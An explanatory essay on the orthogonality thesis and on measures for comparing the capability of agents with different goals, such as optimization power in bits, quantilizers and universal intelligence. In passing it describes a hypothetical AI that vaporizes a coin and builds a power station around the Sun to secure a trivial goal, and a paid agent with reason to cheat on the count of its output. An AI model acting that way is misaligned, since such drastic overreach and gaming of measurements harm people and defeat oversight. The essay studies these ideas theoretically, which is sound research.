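# Cognitive efficiency and technological sophistication: comparing the capability of agents with different goals

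## Why the orthogonality thesis needs a measure of capability

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. If it is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still care only about, say, the number of paperclips in the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis in 2012. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since used it mainly to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality and act on it.

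The orthogonality thesis compares the intelligence of agents with different goals. To say that a machine for making paperclips is as intelligent as a machine for curing diseases, we need a measure on which the two can be equal, and the usual statements of the thesis do not include one. In an online exchange that began in December 2015, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed making the comparison with two quantities, cognitive efficiency and technological sophistication. Nobody in the exchange defined either term, but roughly, cognitive efficiency is how well an agent's thinking serves its goal for the computation, data and time it uses, and technological sophistication is how much the agent can do to the physical world with the techniques it has.

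### Agents and their goals

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. A person planning a journey and a chess program are both agents. Saying that an agent "wants" something means only that it chooses actions in this way to achieve that thing, whether or not it has feelings.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. For example, most people file tax returns only because the consequences of not filing would interfere with other things they want. Some instrumental goals, such as acquiring knowledge and energy or staying in existence, help with nearly any final goal.

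Theorists usually represent a final goal by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts. A thousand paperclips that last a day score the same as one paperclip that lasts a thousand days, and an even chance of two million is worth as much to the agent as one million for certain. The size of the numbers has no meaning of its own, because doubling every score or adding seven to each would not change the agent's choices.

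### Three statements of the thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph in which each point is a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent with almost any final goal could have "more or less any level of intelligence". By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

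An agent can be fully skilled at planning and still have preferences that many philosophers would call unreasonable. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This man always prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at planning, and the man could still plan flawlessly.

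The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only logical possibility, which leaves open how easily anyone could build an intelligent machine with a chosen goal.

Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He also points out that one can always make an agent less intelligent, so the question worth arguing about is whether highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal. Instead of "intelligence", he thinks it would be better to speak of "efficiency", or of the ability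 to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Bostrom's gloss doesn't mention limited resources, which is an important difference.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanatory web article that Yudkowsky and others edited for Arbital, has the boldest wording: "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". It gives the thesis a weak form and a strong form, and explains both with a story in which aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble taking up the offer. They would have to estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for a policy with a high estimate, and they would also remember to grow food and eat it in the meantime.

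Finding policies that yield paperclips is a tractable problem, so some possible agent would work on it without pay, because paperclips are its final goal. This is the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or oddly defective in how it reflects on itself. On this view, the only difficulty in its thinking is finding those policies, and it could do at least as well as people could if aliens paid them to make paperclips.

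The strong form of the orthogonality thesis allows for goals that no agent could achieve, however much it was paid, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. It would be false if having a certain goal were itself a source of difficulty. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this blindness made the rest of its thinking worse. A superintelligence that the aliens paid to make paperclips would not need the blindness and would make more paperclips. According to the Arbital article, it would also count against the thesis if only some goals made it especially hard for an agent to keep its goal or to build a successor that shares it.

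The aliens' offer makes it easy to compare two agents with different final goals. The paid worker and the paperclip maximizer both produce paperclips, so an observer can count the paperclips to see who did better. Without the payment, the two agents would have no common output to count.

### Whether a crude search is enough

Readers of the article could vote on how likely they thought the thesis was, and some put it at 99%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015) commented that this confidence surprised him. He asked whether an "arbitrarily dumb search" with an arbitrarily large amount of computing power would count as an arbitrarily powerful agent, or whether the thesis also requires arbitrarily high efficiency. He preferred the second reading, and on that reading he thought 99% was "clearly crazy". The second reading is the one that matters for forecasting. It is also the only one available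 if "can exist" means physically possible, because any physical system probably has limited resources.

Suppose an agent has a perfect simulator of the world and can compute without limit. It simulates every possible plan that fits into 1,000 binary digits, scores each outcome and carries out the plan with the highest score. There are 2^1000 such plans, or about 10^301, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so no physical machine will ever run this search. But the method is the same for every goal. To turn a maximizer of paperclips into a maximizer of healthy children, a programmer would change only the scoring rule, and the number of simulations would stay the same.

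For agents with unlimited computation, the thesis is nearly trivial. Armstrong says that it "seems trivially true" of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent. However, the Arbital article notes that a computable variant of AIXI can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so an agent with goals about the outside world needs a different design. Christiano thought that the thesis probably holds for agents without limits, and that this is the only robust argument for it, but he added that the argument has no bearing on efficiency.

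Now suppose that a paperclip maximizer and a rival that only wants to spread its own influence have identical large data centres and the same year to work in. Neither can try every plan, so both have to rely on shortcuts, such as approximate models, learned habits and rules for which plans to ignore. Suppose also that the paperclip maximizer must spend a tenth of its computation on keeping these shortcuts directed at paperclips, while its rival needs no such computation. (The tenth is invented, but Christiano listed possibilities of this kind.) The weak form of the thesis still holds, because the paperclip maximizer exists and may be brilliant, but it is permanently behind its rival. Whether efficient minds need this extra computation is a substantial question about how they work, and the example of exhaustive search doesn't help answer it.

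Armstrong tries to extend the thesis from agents with unlimited resources to agents that could run in our world. In his thought experiment, an agent with unlimited resources sets out to design the best paperclip maximizer that could run in our world. He argues that it would succeed, so an efficient paperclip maximizer is possible. This makes it hard to believe that no capable agent could have that goal, but it leaves open whether, on a given machine, the best paperclip maximizer would be as good at its job as the best agent with some other goal would be at its own. Answering that requires a way to compare performance at the two jobs.

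In another comment on Arbital, Anton Geraschenko (2016) complained that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of the thesis but apply a "useful-but-implausible" one, and that they may not notice the switch. He was thinking of what counts as a goal. Most defenders exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and he expected intelligence to impose further restrictions. People can make the same switch with efficiency if they establish the thesis for unlimited searches and then use it to predict machines that might be built. The disagreement continues in an essay of April 2026. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a genius paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among possible minds, but denies that we should expect such a goal to last through training, self-modification and competition, partly because keeping it would use computation.

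### The 95% test

Yudkowsky answered Christiano with a version that has numbers in it. Orthogonality is true, he suggested, if there could be a paperclip maximizer that, set beside any other agent with equivalent resources, is for example "95% as cognitively efficient and ~100% as technologically sophisticated". Write E for cognitive efficiency and T for technological sophistication. The proposal is then that there is a possible paperclip maximizer P such that, for every possible agent A with resources equivalent to P's,

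E(P) ≥ 0.95 × E(A), and T(P) ≈ T(A).

The condition on resources prevents a crude search from passing just because it has an enormous computer, since the search is compared with a better-designed agent that has an equally large one. The phrase "any other agent" makes the test demanding, because P has to come within 5% of the most efficient agent possible, whatever that agent's goal. Christiano wanted a still more demanding test. He wrote that one must be able to replace paperclips with any goal, and he thought failure was much more likely with human values than with paperclips.

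Christiano had also assumed that 95% would not be enough. He had in mind asymptotic equivalence, the condition that an agent's efficiency relative to others approaches 1 as the systems become more sophisticated. An agent can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that efficiency is proportional to the computation an agent has left for useful thought, and that having a certain goal uses up a fixed 10 units. With 20 units in all, the agent is 50% as efficient as a rival whose goal uses up none. With 200 units it reaches 95%, and with 20,000 it reaches 99.95%. This agent satisfies Christiano's condition, but it fails Yudkowsky's 95% test while it has fewer than 200 units. If the goal instead uses up 4% of the computation at every size, the agent stays at 96%, so it always passes the 95% test but never becomes asymptotically equivalent.

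Bostrom's phrase "more or less any level of intelligence" is ambiguous. Christiano noted that it could exclude the very highest levels, which would allow a small, permanent gap in capability between agents with different goals, but he believed Bostrom meant to exclude only low levels. Bostrom's own example of an exception fits Christiano's reading, since it is an unintelligent system that lacks the memory for complicated goals.

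The choice of threshold affected how probable Christiano found the thesis. If 50% efficiency were enough, he would have called it "very likely", but still not as high as 99%. Yudkowsky replied that he had not said 99% lightly, and that the difference made him worry they were not talking about the same thing. His worry was reasonable, because two people could agree about every fact about minds and still assign the thesis very different probabilities if only one of them would accept a 5% shortfall, which Christiano himself thought regrettable but far from catastrophic.

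Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* uses "efficient" in a different sense, which can cause confusion here. It calls an agent instrumentally efficient if humans cannot expect to think of a better strategy than the one the agent selected, given its preferences and its options. This is a yes-or-no standard that compares the agent's strategy with what humans could come up with and ignores the resources the agent used to find it. The exhaustive search described above would meet this standard easily, even though it is extremely wasteful.

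### What the test leaves undefined

Nobody could apply the 95% test as it stands, partly because it lacks a common scale of success. If one agent has made nine billion paperclips and another has proved forty theorems, we can't compare those two figures as a percentage. The agents' utility functions don't immediately solve this, because each has an arbitrary zero and unit.

"Equivalent resources" also needs a definition. One agent may have more memory and the other a faster processor. Two agents may hold the same quantity of data, but if all of it is about metallurgy, it will be more useful for making paperclips than for curing diseases.

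The standard of comparison is also ambiguous. "Any other agent" could mean any agent that exists or any that physics allows, and the percentage has at least two readings. An agent that needs twice as much computation as its rival to reach the same result is 50% as efficient when measured by computation, and so fails the test. But if halving the rival's computation would reduce the rival's result by only 1%, then with equal computation the first agent gets 99% of what the rival gets, and passes when measured by results.

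Technology needs its own measure because an agent may reason superbly but have only hand tools. Yudkowsky gave it a separate figure for a paperclip maximizer to match. Christiano observed that the figures for technology and cognition need not be separate, because asymptotic equivalence in technology amounts to asymptotic equivalence in cognition if "technology" includes cognitive tasks, or if the measure of technology has enough headroom. Better chips and better algorithms are both techniques an agent commands and part of how well it thinks, so a definition has to count them as either technology or cognition before anyone can measure either.

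## Scoring success on one scale when goals differ

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we cannot directly compare a paperclip maximizer's utility with that of a medical agent that wants to cure as many people as possible. In his October 2008 blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky gave this reason for not measuring intelligence by average utility.

Percentage gains have the same problem. An agent that raises its utility from 100 to 110 gains 10%. If we add 900 to every score, the same improvement goes from 1,000 to 1,010, a gain of only 1%. The researcher Alex Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimization by the rate at which utility rises, as Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel recount in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023).

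Ratios of differences in utility stay the same when the zero and unit change. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the middle one is three quarters of the way from worst to best. If we double the numbers and add seven, they become 7, 13 and 15, and the middle one is still three quarters of the way up. So we could give every agent's worst possible outcome a 0 and its best a 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) uses this scale in one of its models of an AI that optimizes for slightly wrong values.

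Scores on the 0-to-1 scale depend too much on the best and worst possible outcomes. If somebody notices that an outcome with utility −96 is also possible, the middle outcome moves from 75% to 99% of the way up, although the agent has done nothing new. At the other end, a paperclip maximizer that converts a whole planet scores close to 0% if its best possible outcome is a galaxy of paperclips. A utility function with no upper limit has no best outcome to set the top of the scale.

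### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky's proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (also October 2008), was to measure how rare an agent's success is. The calculation needs the agent's ranking of outcomes and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the agent's choice. Take the outcome the agent achieved and add up the base probabilities of all outcomes that it likes at least as much. The result is the chance of doing as well by luck. Optimization power is the number of times one must halve 1 to reach that chance:

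OP(x) = −log2 P(U(Y) ≥ U(x)),

where x is the achieved outcome, U is the agent's utility function and Y is an outcome drawn at random from the base distribution. Only the order of the utilities matters, so their zero and unit drop out.

Suppose there are a million equally likely outcomes. The paperclip maximizer brings about the one it ranks 1,000th. A random draw would do at least as well once in 1,000 tries, so the agent scores log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. The medical agent brings about the outcome it ranks 10th. A random draw would do at least as well once in 100,000 tries, so this agent scores about 16.6 bits. The medical agent therefore did better by its own standards than the paperclip maximizer did by its own, and its success was a hundred times less likely to happen by chance.

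The measure uses a logarithm because real successes are so improbable. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book. But the logarithm also makes the same percentage gap mean different things at different scores. If the 95% test is read as applying to bits, the paperclip maximizer would need 15.8 bits to come within 5% of the medical agent, a small difference that means reaching about 18th place in its ranking instead of 10th. For agents that score 1,000 bits, a 5% shortfall is 50 bits, which makes the weaker agent's result about 10^15 times easier to match by luck.

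Bits from independent tasks add up. An agent that lands in its best quarter of outcomes on one task (2 bits) and its best eighth on another (3 bits) is in its best thirty-second overall (5 bits). A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states and one solution scores 3 bits for solving it once and 6 for solving it twice, although it has not become any better at puzzles. A fair comparison therefore has to give both agents the same number of tasks.

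Any comparison of scores also has to allow for luck. A process that chooses at random will score 10 bits or more about once in a thousand runs. The score is the −log2 of the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. When there are many outcomes and few ties, a random choice makes that fraction equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is about 1.44 bits.

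Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also depends on the resources an agent uses and the range of problems it can handle. Another commenter showed why the distinction matters with the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, so his optimization power has greatly increased even though he is no more intelligent.

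Some goals also limit how high an agent can score. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. Half of all outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast power station around the Sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. A paperclip maximizer with the same abilities could score thousands of bits. This is a problem for the orthogonality thesis, which needs a measure on which the two agents score equally.

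### Choosing the base distribution

Yudkowsky meant the base distribution to describe what would happen if no optimizer were at work, so that the score reflects how surprised we would be by the result. In simple examples, we can count the outcomes and treat them as equally likely. In other cases, the choice of distribution can affect the score more than anything the agent does.

Suppose an agent's goal is to find the shortest computer program that prints the human genome. One of Yudkowsky's critics observed that the task is probably equally hard whether the agent searches programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. Yet if all programs are equally likely, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same answer, because the longest programs can then have that many more binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of possible programs.

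A more realistic base distribution would reflect the agent's surroundings. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. If we count all states of the world equally, both score the same number of bits. To score the desert taco higher, we have to make it less probable in the base distribution, which requires already knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place. The commenter concluded that finding the right distribution is "the entire problem".

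One way to avoid judging each case separately is to put a reference agent in the same environment and use its results as the base distribution. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a May 2024 post, describes this method and mentions that the reference agent could be one that does nothing. The method treats all goals alike, but it favours agents that want unusual things. The world will contain a stable atmosphere next year whether or not anyone acts, and it almost certainly won't contain a moon made of paperclips. An agent that wants the atmosphere preserved would score almost nothing for succeeding, however skilled it was.

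### Ord's ten million digits

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in comments on both of Yudkowsky's posts. He described two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. In the other, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings solve the alternating task (0101… and 1010…), so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings encode pleasant songs, so a song scores less, even though composing music takes real ability and a few lines of code solve the alternating task almost instantly.

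Yudkowsky replied that the alternating task looks easy because our minds find, without noticeable effort, the short program that solves it. A mind that could not see the pattern might struggle with every digit, and might find songs easy. If an agent could only submit random strings to a tester that accepts or rejects them, the alternating task really would be harder. He thought impressiveness was a more complicated notion, which one should build out of optimization power. He also said it is more natural to speak of optimization over many problems than over one.

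*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* had already argued that how easy a space is to search depends on the searcher. On a smooth slope, natural selection climbs in small steps, while a human engineer can calculate where the top is and jump there. The essay accepted only random selection as a neutral case.

This defends the number reasonably well as a measure of rarity, but rarity was supposed to help us compare capability. A commenter pointed out that the alternating task stays easy if the tester reports how close each string is to a solution, because the agent can then correct the digits one at a time. Ord also asked about a travelling-salesman problem, in which the agent must find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If exactly two strings of the same length encoded acceptable routes, solving it would score the same 9,999,999 bits as printing alternating digits.

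Using a universal prior as the base distribution deals with half of Ord's objection. This prior gives more probability to things that a short computer program can produce, and each extra binary digit of program halves the probability. If the shortest program that prints alternating digits is 100 binary digits long, printing them scores roughly 100 bits. However, the score doesn't account for how long the program runs. A program that tries every route in turn is also short, so the travelling-salesman solution would score little too, even if finding it took longer than the age of the universe.

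### Scoring a whole system

Yudkowsky's formula scores one outcome at a time. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version that scores a whole system, to help check whether a training method works equally well for different goals. His version compares the system with a quantilizer, an agent that ranks the available actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of them. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2016 as a design for capable AI that does not optimize too hard, and Cross and colleagues recommend them for the same reason.

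A system's score is −log2 q for the quantilizer that does equally well on average. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with utilities from 1 to 1,000, and the system averages 950. A random pick from the best 101 actions also averages 950, so q is 0.101 and the system scores 3.3 bits. A system that acts at random matches the quantilizer that picks from all the actions, so q is 1 and the score is 0. The sizes of the utilities now affect the score, but only through a comparison of two averages on the same scale, so changing the scale's zero or unit still makes no difference.

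Hubinger's version doesn't give a unique score when many of the best actions are equally good. Suppose the top 0.1% of actions are all tied. A random pick from the top 0.1% then does as well as one from the top 0.01% or the top 0.0001%. A system that performs at this level matches all three quantilizers, so its score could be 10, 13 or 20 bits. Hubinger noted that this problem doesn't arise if a more selective quantilizer always does strictly better. But that condition rules out every goal that an agent can fully satisfy in more than one way, including the goal about the coin.

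Hubinger suggested using a universal prior over policies, or complete rules for how to act, as the base distribution. An agent's score is then roughly the length of the shortest program that would do as well. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that her own measure, goal-directed intelligence, is nearly the same but corrects for the length of the goal's description.

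The correction matters because a program that pursues a goal usually has to contain a description of that goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best planning method takes 10,000 bits to describe, a description of paperclips takes 500 and a description of healthy children takes 5,000. The shortest good programs for the two goals are then 10,500 and 15,000 bits long. Without the correction, the agent that wants healthy children appears more capable by 4,500 bits, although both agents plan in the same way. Subtracting the length of each goal's description gives both agents a score of 10,000 bits.

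In full, Kosoy's measure is

g = (length of the shortest policy that does at least as well) − (length of the goal's description) − (a penalty for contrived beliefs about the environment),

with whichever goal and beliefs make g largest. The subtractions also prevent a kind of cheating. Any behaviour is perfect for some goal, since we can always invent a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Yudkowsky's example is the theory that the lottery wanted 6-39-45-46-48-36 to win on a certain day. Describing such a goal takes about as many digits as describing the behaviour itself, so g comes out near zero.

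Kosoy's first version counted computing time and memory as well as length, which would distinguish the travelling-salesman problem from the alternating digits. But someone has to decide how much weight to give time and memory. Even the version that counts only length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every score by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when comparing scores of 10,000 and 20,000 but could easily reverse the order of 10,000 and 10,050.

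### A gamble that scores too well

All the measures based on ranking have another weakness when an agent faces uncertainty. For example, three equally likely outcomes might have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An agent can choose a safe option that guarantees 3, or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 4. The safe option has an expected utility of 3, while the gamble's is only 2, which is worse than the 2.33 average for a random outcome.

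Measured in bits, the worst outcome scores 0, because all three outcomes are at least as good as it. The middle outcome scores −log2(2/3), or about 0.58, and the best scores −log2(1/3), or about 1.58. The safe option therefore gets 0.58 bits and the gamble gets half of 1.58, or 0.79, so the agent would earn a higher score for choosing worse than chance.

This happens because the averaging uses bits instead of utilities. On the agent's own utility scale, the middle outcome is 75% of the way from worst to best, but in bits it is only 37%. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out more generally that a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine how to rank gambles, and that anyone who uses bits as values for this purpose is again maximizing a numerical reward.

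MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave this example in an August 2023 follow-up. They had been looking for a measure that uses the sizes of utilities but doesn't depend on their zero or unit. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome and calculating what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of that utility, which gives a score of 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with utility −996 and zero probability raises the score to 1.58 bits. They wrote that such additions can make the score arbitrarily low, but their formula moves it towards Yudkowsky's figure. Either way, an outcome that can't happen should not affect the score.

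Another method, by John Wentworth, gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the expected number of bits needed to encode the outcome. However, each bit saved equals one unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits saved.

### Six conditions and what they leave

In the follow-up they wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should take the base distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces and a utility function, and return a score that meets these conditions:

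1. A small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its base level scores 0.
5. Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an agent takes action a with probability λ and action b otherwise, it scores λ times the score of a plus (1 − λ) times the score of b.
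7. The measure is interesting and not weird. In particular, it should lead to insights that expected utility does not already provide.

They proved that the first six conditions leave almost nothing but expected utility itself. Condition 6 means that an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. By condition 5, these outcome scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two sets of numbers can do this only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Condition 4 then fixes the constant, and what remains is

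score = α × (expected utility with the action − expected utility under the base distribution),

where α is a positive number that may depend on the goal and the base distribution. To meet conditions 2 and 3, α has to cancel the unit of utility. One can do that by choosing two outcomes and dividing by the difference in utility between them.

The comparison between agents with different goals now depends on α, which the conditions do not determine. Suppose the paperclip maximizer gains 3 units of utility. It scores 0.3 if the two reference outcomes are 10 units apart, and 0.75 if they are 4 units apart. If the medical agent scores 0.5, which agent did better depends on the choice of reference outcomes.

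Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the base distribution is less arbitrary. The safe option then scores 0.39 standard deviations and the gamble −0.20. Rarer achievements still score higher, and an agent that achieves an all-or-nothing goal with a base probability of one in a million scores about 1,000. But extreme outcomes can dominate the standard deviation, and for some distributions it is infinite.

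Yudkowsky's measure meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the other formal ones. It is not continuous, because when a slightly worse outcome improves until it ties with the achieved one, the measure suddenly counts its whole probability. Some readers doubted the conditions. If a person wants money, and an ordinary job pays better than a successful armed robbery, condition 5 gives the job the higher score, although the robbery is harder to carry out. Condition 5 is therefore unsuited to a measure of difficulty, but it is easier to defend here because the orthogonality thesis is about how well agents serve their goals.

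### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping condition 6. His measure scores an action by the smallest change to the base distribution that would raise expected utility as much as the action did. An agent that changes the world a lot for a small gain gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a base distribution p and a changed distribution p′, it is the sum over all outcomes of p × log2(p/p′). In the example with three outcomes, the safe option makes a drastic change by making the middle outcome certain. But the agent could also reach an expected utility of 3 by lowering the probability of the worst outcome from 1/3 to 1/6 and raising that of the best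 from 1/3 to 1/2. This is the smallest disturbance that works, at 0.14 bits. An action that lowers expected utility has a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss. The gamble's score is −0.02.

| Measure | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (random outcome: 2.33) | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Hubinger's bits | 0.36 | none, as it does worse than chance |
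| Standard deviations above the base average | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five conditions and has no arbitrary α. But without condition 6, the score of a gamble is not the average of the scores of its parts. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely. Raising the chance of the good outcome to 75% scores 0.21 bits. This is also an even mixture of doing nothing, which scores 0, and certain success, which scores infinity. The divergence is infinite whenever the change removes all probability from something that could have happened, so two agents that are both certain to achieve their best outcomes tie at infinity, even if one of them only had to flip a switch.

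### Proposals since 2023

Later authors have mostly addressed a different question. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how far we can regard a system as pursuing a goal by how much better a utility function predicts its behaviour than chance does. The predictions come from policies that are as random as possible at each level of competence, so a mediocre agent can still count as pursuing its goal. An agent that always takes the best of eight actions is 3 bits more predictable than one that chooses at random. This measure could help identify an agent's goal before anyone scores its success, but an agent can pursue a goal consistently and still be poor at achieving it.

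In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) divide the resources a random walk would need to solve a problem by the resources the organism uses, and take the base-10 logarithm as the organism's score. They applied this to amoebae moving towards a chemical and to flatworms regrowing their heads in the presence of barium, and found ratios from about 200 to 10^21, or scores from roughly 2.3 to 21. The score puts organisms with very different problems on one scale. But the resources a random walk needs grow very quickly with the number of possibilities, so a high score may reflect the size of the space as well as the organism's skill, as it did with Ord's alternating digits.

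Cross and colleagues describe optimization with a number k, the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0 the base distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest utility. In their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, each outcome's new probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(k × utility). One could score an agent by finding the k at which the Boltzmann optimizer matches the agent's expected utility, much as Hubinger did with quantilizers. With the utilities 0, 3 and 4 rescaled to 0, 0.75 and 1, the safe option corresponds to a k of about 1.1. Without rescaling, k would be 0.27, so the score depends on the extreme utilities, as the 0-to-1 scale does. The general definition also allows an optimizer that puts all probability on the best outcome at any k above zero, so k has a definite meaning only after one has chosen a type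 of optimizer.

*Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) starts from an existing measure that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Somebody has to specify the reward for that measure, so McCane proposes a quantity called intervention complexity as a standard reward for every agent. Using the same reward for every agent would remove the problem of incompatible units, but a paperclip maximizer's score would then depend on how well it does at something other than making paperclips.

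## Testing agents with different goals on the same tasks

If two agents with different goals do the same task, we can count their results instead of comparing their utilities. But if the task is making paperclips, the count measures the capability of an agent with a medical goal only if that agent had a reason to try. We can pay it to do the task, or choose a task that helps with its goal.

### Paying one agent to do the other's work

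The story of the aliens who buy paperclips can be turned into a procedure:

1. Choose a task with a result that anyone can count, such as paperclips made in a year.
2. Give both agents equivalent resources and the same deadline.
3. Promise the medical agent a payment it values, such as a number of cured patients for every paperclip.
4. Count each agent's paperclips.
5. Swap the roles. Pay the paperclip maximizer in paperclips for every patient it cures, and count the cures.

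In each round, both agents have the same task, scale, resources and deadline. They differ in why they want the result, and may also differ in design. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis predicts that, however well a paid agent does, some agent that wants the result for its own sake could do as well.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer makes 970 million paperclips and the paid medical agent makes a billion. In the second round, the paperclip maximizer cures 9,600 patients and the medical agent cures 10,000. The paperclip maximizer has reached 97% of the medical agent's result on the first task and 96% on the second. These percentages are meaningful because both counts have a natural zero and the comparison doesn't require converting paperclips into cures.

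The medical agent will put its full effort into making paperclips only if the reward is worth more to it than any other use of its resources, and only if it believes we will deliver the reward. Suppose it can use an hour of machine time either to make 1,000 paperclips or to cure two patients directly. If we offer one cure per 1,000 paperclips, it will make none, however good it would be at making them. If we offer three, it will make paperclips, except in any hours when it could cure more than three patients by itself. A large reward also gives the agent a strong reason to cheat, so we need a reliable way to count the paperclips.

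Some agents will not do certain tasks for any reward. An agent that wants as few paperclips as possible would still make them if we destroyed two others for each one it made. But an agent whose goal is never to make a paperclip itself would not make one for any reward, because doing so would defeat its goal.

Neither agent needs to be paid to get good at physics and engineering, because both need energy, accurate predictions and working machines. A paperclip maximizer that estimates the consequences of research at least as well as we do would see that studying electromagnetism helps it make paperclips, and would study it even without curiosity. The Arbital article on the orthogonality thesis argues that anyone who expects the agent to neglect electromagnetism is claiming to know a better way to produce paperclips than the agent does.

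However, some instrumental tasks are more valuable to one agent than to another. A forecast of next year's malaria cases is worth much more to the medical agent, so the paperclip maximizer would sensibly stop working on it earlier and produce a worse forecast. The fairest comparisons use instrumental tasks that both agents need about equally, such as generating electricity.

### Universal intelligence

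A short list of tasks may happen to suit one of the agents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid choosing a list by including every task that a computer can simulate. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), and the agent responds with an action. The agent learns what to aim for from the reward, without language, much as a dog learns from food in training.

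The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in the universal prior.

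There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The next number could be 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

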